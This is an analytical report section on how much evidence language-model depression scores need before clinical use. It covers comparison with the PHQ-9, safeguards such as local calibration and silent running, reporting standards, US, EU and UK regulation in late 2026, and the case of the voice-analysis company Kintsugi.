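### How much evidence each use needs

The harm from an error depends on how people use the score, so the evidence required should too. *FDA Perspective* (Gupta, 2025), a presentation by a manager at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), takes this approach. A tool that measures symptom severity needs evidence that it is accurate and stable over repeated measurements. A tool that tracks symptoms may also need data from the same patients over time, to show that it detects clinically meaningful changes. The table applies this idea to the main uses of a language score.

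| Use | What an error can do | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Research on groups | Lead to a wrong conclusion | Reliability, and validity for the condition studied |
| Prompting a clinician to ask about mood | Waste a few minutes, or falsely reassure | A test on similar conversations in another clinic |
| Screening | Leave depression untreated, or send healthy people for assessment | The above, plus local accuracy in each patient group and a comparison with a questionnaire |
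| Monitoring treatment | Prolong a treatment that isn't working, or stop one that is | Proof that the score changes when the patient does |
| Diagnosis | Lead to the wrong treatment | Close agreement with diagnostic interviews, a way to rule out other causes, and trials |
| Suicide risk | Contribute to a death, or to an unnecessary emergency intervention | Large prospective studies with enough suicide attempts to count the misses, and trials |

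Prompting is the safest clinical use because the clinician talks to the patient before anything else happens. But it can gradually turn into screening if busy doctors start asking about mood only when the software flags a patient. They would then not ask the one in five depressed patients whom the software misses.

Suicide risk is the hardest case, partly because suicide attempts are rare. Suppose 5 in 1,000 patients will attempt suicide in the next three months. A score with 80% sensitivity and specificity would flag four of those five and 199 others, so about 2% of the people flagged would attempt suicide. The fifth person would get a low score, which might lead a clinician to ask fewer questions. The research on detecting suicide risk from text is also weak. *Is it possible to detect suicide risk on social media?* (2026) rated seven studies for risk of bias, and none had a low overall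 risk.

### What the score adds to a questionnaire

The PHQ-9 takes a few minutes and costs almost nothing, so a language score has to offer something the questionnaire doesn't. For patients who have already filled it in, the score may add very little. Suppose the PHQ-9 correlates at 0.60 with a clinician's rating of severity, the language score correlates at 0.40 with that rating, and the two correlate at 0.50 with each other. The questionnaire alone explains 36% of the variation in the clinician's ratings. Adding the language score raises this by

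$$\frac{(0.40 - 0.60\times0.50)^2}{1-0.50^2} \approx 0.013$$

or about one percentage point. For patients with no questionnaire, the language score alone would explain 16%.

The best argument for language scores is that many questionnaires never get filled in. Tieleman and colleagues cite an analysis of eight remote health studies with more than 100,000 participants, who stayed in a study for a median of only 5.5 days. They also cite a study of a mental health app in which more depressed participants were more likely to drop out early. People who weren't improving stopped filling in the PHQ-9 sooner than people who were, so the completed questionnaires exaggerated the improvement.

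These are good reasons to want another measure, but nobody has shown that language scores work for people who skip questionnaires. Every user in Tieleman and colleagues' test group had completed the PHQ-9. The team could have tested the model on users who hadn't by picking some at random and persuading them, perhaps with payment, to answer the questions once. Language scores also can't help with people who have stopped using the app, because they no longer write anything to score.

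Tieleman and colleagues also argue, correctly, that a score adds least during a clinical assessment, where a clinician is already rating the patient. Unfortunately, these assessments tend to produce the most accurate scores.

Another possible benefit is *passive monitoring*, estimating symptoms from conversations people already have. Tieleman and colleagues cite research in which regular symptom tracking improved outcomes, and warnings about patients who weren't progressing reduced deterioration and dropout. But that research used established measures such as questionnaires, so its results apply to language scores only if those scores detect the same changes, which Tieleman and colleagues' study couldn't test.

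They consider the model good enough to monitor broad levels of severity because 88% of its estimates fell within one severity band of the correct one. But putting every user in the "moderately severe" band would have achieved 80%, because most users were in that band or next to it. The model also rated 20 of the 127 severely depressed users, the people a monitoring service most needs to find, as moderate or milder.

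The third possible benefit is a lower burden on patients. There is evidence that long and frequent questionnaires lead to careless answers, so asking less often could improve the answers. One option is to give the questionnaire only to patients whom the software has flagged. The table compares this with two simpler policies for 1,000 patients, 100 of them depressed. It assumes that sensitivity and specificity are both 85% for the questionnaire and 80% for the language score, and that the errors of the two are independent.

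| Policy | Questionnaires completed | Depressed people found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire for everyone | 1,000 | 85 | 135 |
| Language score alone | 0 | 80 | 180 |
| Questionnaire only for flagged patients | 260 | 68 | 27 |

Using the score first spares 740 people a few minutes each and prevents 108 false alarms, but it misses 17 more depressed people. This is a poor choice for a clinic that could easily hand everyone a form in the waiting room, but it makes more sense for a telephone service that currently screens almost nobody.

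A language score could also help check the questionnaire. Tieleman and colleagues had a language model compare 750 users' PHQ-9 answers with their conversations. It found that the conversation contradicted the total score in 10% of cases, and in a third of cases where the user had reported minimal symptoms. Some of these contradictions may be the model's mistakes. But a clinician might well want to know if a patient who ticked "not at all" for sleep problems had described lying awake all week.

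Replacing the PHQ-9 entirely with a single estimated total would have a serious drawback, because the clinician wouldn't know how a patient would have answered the question about thoughts of death and self-harm. Among the Ash users, 61% reported having had such thoughts at least some of the time.

### Evidence from clinical use

No trial appears to have given clinicians a symptom score computed from patients' words and then measured whether those patients did better. The closest is a small trial of software that gives therapists other kinds of feedback based on transcripts.

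In *Effects of an Artificial Intelligence Platform for Behavioral Interventions on Depression*, Sadeh-Sharvit, Del Camp and colleagues (2023) studied 47 adults starting therapy at a clinic in Missouri. For about half of them, the therapist used a program from Eleos Health, which employed some of the researchers. The program transcribed the sessions, reported which therapy techniques the therapist had used, drafted the notes and graphed patients' questionnaire results.

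Over two months, the average PHQ-9 total fell from 9.1 to 6.0 with the software and from 8.4 to 6.7 without it. The change did not differ significantly between the groups for depression or anxiety, and only 32 patients provided outcomes, but the researchers concluded that therapy with the software was more effective.

The therapists had also chosen whether to join the software group, so the more enthusiastic ones may have joined. Patients in that group attended 5.2 sessions on average, compared with 3.1 in the other. The software may have led them to attend more, or their therapists may have been more engaging. Even a clear benefit would have been hard to attribute to the transcripts, because the program did several other things too.

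A convincing trial would have to be much larger. If giving clinicians the scores lowers the average PHQ-9 total by 1.5 points, and totals have a standard deviation of 5, detecting the difference with 80% power requires about 175 patients per group. If each therapist treats 20 patients and outcomes among patients of the same therapist correlate at 0.05, the requirement rises to about 340 per group. Ideally, a third group of clinicians would receive PHQ-9 results instead of language scores. Otherwise, a benefit might only show that clinicians do better with some measure of symptoms than with none.

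### Safeguards

Until such trials exist, a clinic that wants to use a score can at least guard against known failures. The first step is to write down which patients and conversations the score is for, who sees it, and what they may do with it. Otherwise, staff could end up using a score to decide who gets therapy when researchers tested it as a prompt for family doctors.

The supplier then needs to lock the whole configuration, including the transcription software. Otherwise an update could reverse most decisions, as Lin's switch between two Llama models did. Locking makes the clinic wait for improvements. Before accepting an update, the clinic can run both versions on a few hundred stored transcripts and count how many decisions change.

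Local calibration guards against a score that is too high or too low for the clinic's patients. Lin's recalibration showed that even 40 local participants can help. Accuracy may still differ between groups, as it did between Black and white Facebook users. The clinic should ask for external validation results, with confidence intervals, for each language and major group it serves. If the supplier has tested the score on only 12 depressed people from a group, the clinic shouldn't rely on it for that group.

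The next safeguard is a period of *silent running*, in which the software scores real visits but clinicians don't see the results. This exposes practical problems, such as failed recordings or transcripts that mix up the speakers. It also shows how much work the flags will create. Based on the figures at the start of this section, a practice with 1,000 visits a month would get 260 flags, which would take 87 hours to follow up at 20 minutes each. A clinic that can't spare the time should find this out before promising patients that someone will act on the results.

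Accuracy can also drift after launch as patients, microphones or interview habits change. A change in the share of visits flagged is easy to notice. If the software normally flags 26% of 250 visits a week, a rise to 40% in one week is almost certainly not chance. A fall in sensitivity is much harder to detect. Distinguishing a sensitivity of 70% from 80% takes about 140 depressed patients, which means assessing about 1,400 patients if 10% are depressed. The clinic also has to assess some patients who were not flagged, to find the cases the software misses.

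Clinician review catches errors only if clinicians are willing to disagree with the software. Gupta lists over-reliance among the risks of diagnostic tools. In the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), one of the agency's outside advisers argued that reminders alone can't overcome people's tendency to trust automated systems. A representative of the American Psychiatric Association said at the same meeting that clinicians often ignore frequent alerts. Doctors can therefore follow incorrect flags or dismiss correct ones.

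Clinicians can reduce over-reliance on the score by recording their own impression before they see it. Showing them the passages a language model cites for its rating may also help, but those passages didn't necessarily determine the rating. Reviewers also need enough time. One of the advisers asked how to stop companies from meeting a human-review requirement with too few staff, and a speaker replied that the rules would have to require enough licensed professionals for the number of users.

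Clinics need a separate process for urgent risk, because even an accurate depression score comes too late if it arrives the morning after a patient mentions a plan to end her life. The clinic has to decide who will check for such statements, how quickly, and what they will do at night or on weekends. In a trial of the therapy chatbot Therabot, software looked for signs of a crisis, and people also reviewed every message. The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) also suggests that therapy software include a crisis plan agreed on beforehand by patient and clinician, and a button that reaches help with one tap. Patients need to know if nobody is monitoring their conversations, since they may assume that somebody is.

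Patients should be able to refuse scoring without losing care. A patient who agrees to a recording that helps a doctor write notes has not agreed to a depression score. Kintsugi, a company that analysed patients' voices for signs of depression, described its software as running in the background and "invisible to the patient" in its slides for the FDA meeting, *Voice Biomarker AI in Mental Health*. Patients can't object to scoring they don't know about. The clinic also has to limit who can see the scores and recordings, how long it keeps them, and the supplier's use of them to train other products.

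Patients also need a way to contest a score. The man with the sleep trouble might have a depression flag in his record because the software attributed his sister's remark to him. He should be able to see the flag, have a clinician reassess him and get the record corrected. Otherwise the next doctor may read "depression" in his notes and take it as established.

### Reporting standards

Two tools help readers judge whether a study supports any of this. The first is a reporting checklist for studies that build or test prediction models. Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024), in *TRIPOD+AI statement*, developed it through two survey rounds, with 170 and 200 respondents, and a consensus meeting. It has 27 main items and replaces a version from 2015. Researchers should report, among other things:

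- the model's intended purpose and users
- how they decided on the sample size
- whether the people who assessed the outcome were blind to the model's inputs
- how they chose any threshold, and whether they recalibrated the model
- accuracy in key subgroups, with confidence intervals
- enough detail for others to run the model on new people
- how users should handle poor or missing input

For a language-model rating, enough detail to run the model means the entire configuration, including the software version. The item on poor input also matters for transcripts, because a clinic needs to know whether to trust a score when the transcription software got a third of the words wrong.

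Collins and colleagues stress that the checklist is about transparency and doesn't measure quality. A study could report every item and still have tested its model on interviews that contain the answers. A model that works in one clinic also still needs testing in the next. Collins and colleagues write that "there is no such thing as a validated prediction model", and they prefer the word "evaluation" to "validation".

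The second tool, *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025), does assess quality. It updates an earlier tool for judging the risk of bias in prediction models. One part covers how researchers built a model and the other how they tested it. Each part examines the participants and data sources, the predictors, the outcome and the analysis. Reviewers also rate whether the participants, predictors and outcome fit the reviewers' own question. The tool has 16 questions on development and 18 on evaluation, according to *Traditional statistics and artificial intelligence-based prognostic models for predicting type 2 diabetes*, a review that used it.

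The tool's two parts are useful for language scores because a badly built model can still be tested fairly. A clinic considering a finished product should care most about the evaluation. The analysis questions cover several problems that make small studies misleading. *Explainable and Interpretable AI for Voice and Speech Analysis in Clinical Care* (2026), which applied the tool to speech research, lists sample size, data leakage and overfitting among them. The 2015 study that reported 100% accuracy in predicting psychosis would do badly on these questions. Criterion contamination should come up in the questions about the outcome, if the reviewer asks how the clinicians arrived at their ratings.

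### Regulation in late 2026

In the United States, regulation depends mainly on what the maker intends its software to do. Gupta defines a digital mental health diagnostic as a device intended to contribute to a patient's assessment, evaluation, monitoring or diagnosis, so software can count as one without making a diagnosis. The FDA doesn't treat all health software as a device, and it chooses not to enforce its rules for some low-risk functions. At the November 2025 meeting, a speaker from the American Psychological Association said that software that drafts clinicians' notes might evolve towards diagnosis. If a company added a depression score to such a product in an update, the product's legal status might change.

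The FDA has authorised few diagnostic tools for mental health. Gupta's examples were two computerised tests that help assess ADHD and two products that help clinicians diagnose autism in children. None scores depression from speech. A new kind of tool may therefore have to go through the *De Novo* pathway, for lower-risk devices with no equivalent on the market. The FDA can attach conditions, such as clinical testing before sale and a plan for checking performance afterwards.

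At a meeting on generative AI mental health devices on 6 November 2025, the FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, about a hypothetical chatbot that a doctor prescribes as therapy for depression. It then asked what would change if the chatbot also diagnosed people with no clinician involved, which the committee considered much riskier. Its members said that a diagnosis requires ruling out other illnesses, judging severity and detecting suicidal thoughts, and that current AI systems could not do these things reliably. They wanted close agreement with clinicians' diagnoses, extensive randomised trials, and a way for the device to stop or call for help when it was uncertain.

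The committee only gives advice, and it wasn't asked about scores that a clinician reads before making the decision. Its views on autonomous diagnosis therefore don't settle how the FDA should treat most language scores. But its advice that studies count false negatives and recruit patients like those in ordinary care applies equally to these scores.

The FDA seems to have taken no public action on the subject since. *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?* (Moen, 2026), a status page from the maker of a mental health app, reports no new guidance and no second meeting as of 29 September 2026. The FDA's list of authorised AI devices had grown to 1,614, but none used generative AI for a mental health condition.

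In the European Union, the Medical Device Regulation covers software whose maker intends it to help diagnose or monitor illness. If the software informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment, an independent body must usually approve it before sale. The EU's AI Act treats such products as high-risk if they use AI and adds requirements on data quality, record-keeping and human oversight, but these had not taken effect for medical devices by late 2026. In Great Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency regulates software for diagnosis or monitoring as a medical device. Data protection law in both places gives extra protection to health information, which includes any depression score linked to a named patient, even a wrong one.

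### Kintsugi

Kintsugi, whose software analysed about 20 seconds of speech for signs of depression and anxiety, spent years seeking FDA authorisation and closed in February 2026 without it. The software analysed the sound of the voice rather than the words, but a company selling a language score for the same purpose would face similar questions.

Accounts differ on whether Kintsugi ever submitted its FDA application. Digital Health Hub's website listed it as "pending", and the company's slides from November 2025 mention a main study "in its FDA De Novo submission". *It's not easy to get depression-detecting AI through the FDA* (Hart, 2026) reported that the company ran out of money "waiting for its final submission", which could mean that it had submitted the application or that it hadn't. *Kintsugi's Next Chapter*, the closing letter from founder Grace Chang, doesn't settle the question.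 But *How to Get Your Gen AI Device to Market* (2026), a blog post by the regulatory consultancy Innolitics, states that Kintsugi "never even got to file".

Innolitics is probably right that Kintsugi never filed its FDA submission. The FDA's minutes of the November meeting, about three months before the company closed, call the submission "upcoming". The slides also show that Kintsugi was still discussing the design of some studies with the FDA in 2025, including studies of clinical usefulness and of how people would use the product. If Kintsugi never filed, the FDA never rejected the software or ruled on whether it worked.

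On one reading of the case, the regulator asked for proper evidence. The slides discuss a minimum of 75% for both sensitivity and specificity, with no result for 35% of people. In a practice with 1,000 patients, 100 of them depressed, software that just met that minimum would find about 49 of the 100 and wrongly flag about 146 other people, if it were equally likely to give a result for anyone. About one flag in four would be correct. Doctors already recognise about half of depressed patients without help. The software might find different patients, but showing that this improved their care would take the kind of study that Kintsugi was still discussing.

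Innolitics also explains that a regulator would want this evidence before sale because companies often promise to collect data later but have little reason to pay for it once they can sell the product. At the meeting, a speaker from the consumer group Public Citizen similarly complained that the FDA too often approves products first and looks for problems afterwards.

The other reading is that the pathway suits this kind of software poorly. Kintsugi had four one-hour meetings with the FDA between 2022 and 2025. Nico, in *4 Years in Limbo*, a newsletter on failed start-ups, puts the cost of the process at more than $16 million of the $28 million the company had raised, with another $1 million to $4 million still needed. Chang told Hart that the company spent much of the time teaching the regulator about AI, and government shutdowns caused further delays. Hart adds that the rules suit devices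 like pacemakers, which hardly change after approval, whereas AI developers want to keep improving their models.

According to Kintsugi's slides, fewer than 4% of US primary care visits include mental health screening, and the company argued that an imperfect tool would be far better than that. Innolitics, which sells regulatory advice, points out that other companies avoid the authorisation process by calling similar products "wellness" tools. Kintsugi sought authorisation and went under, while less cautious companies can sell products with little evidence behind them.

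The complaint about cost and delay is stronger than the complaint about locked models. A clinic can't interpret test results if it receives a different version of the model from the one tested, and the FDA already has a procedure that lets makers plan updates in advance. The low screening rate is a problem, but it doesn't show that voice analysis is the answer, since clinics could also hand out more questionnaires. Authorisation would not have guaranteed survival either. Innolitics lists several companies that failed after the FDA authorised their products, in its view because insurers wanted evidence of benefit in everyday care and the companies had no money left to collect it.

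Kintsugi released most of its technology for anyone to use. Nicholas Cummins, a speech researcher at King's College London, told Hart that open releases often lack the detailed records of training and testing that regulators expect, so another company would probably have to add its own data and validate the model again. An employer or insurer screening people's calls without going through the FDA could start much sooner. Chang considers such misuse unlikely and thinks the greater risk is that nobody will use the technology.
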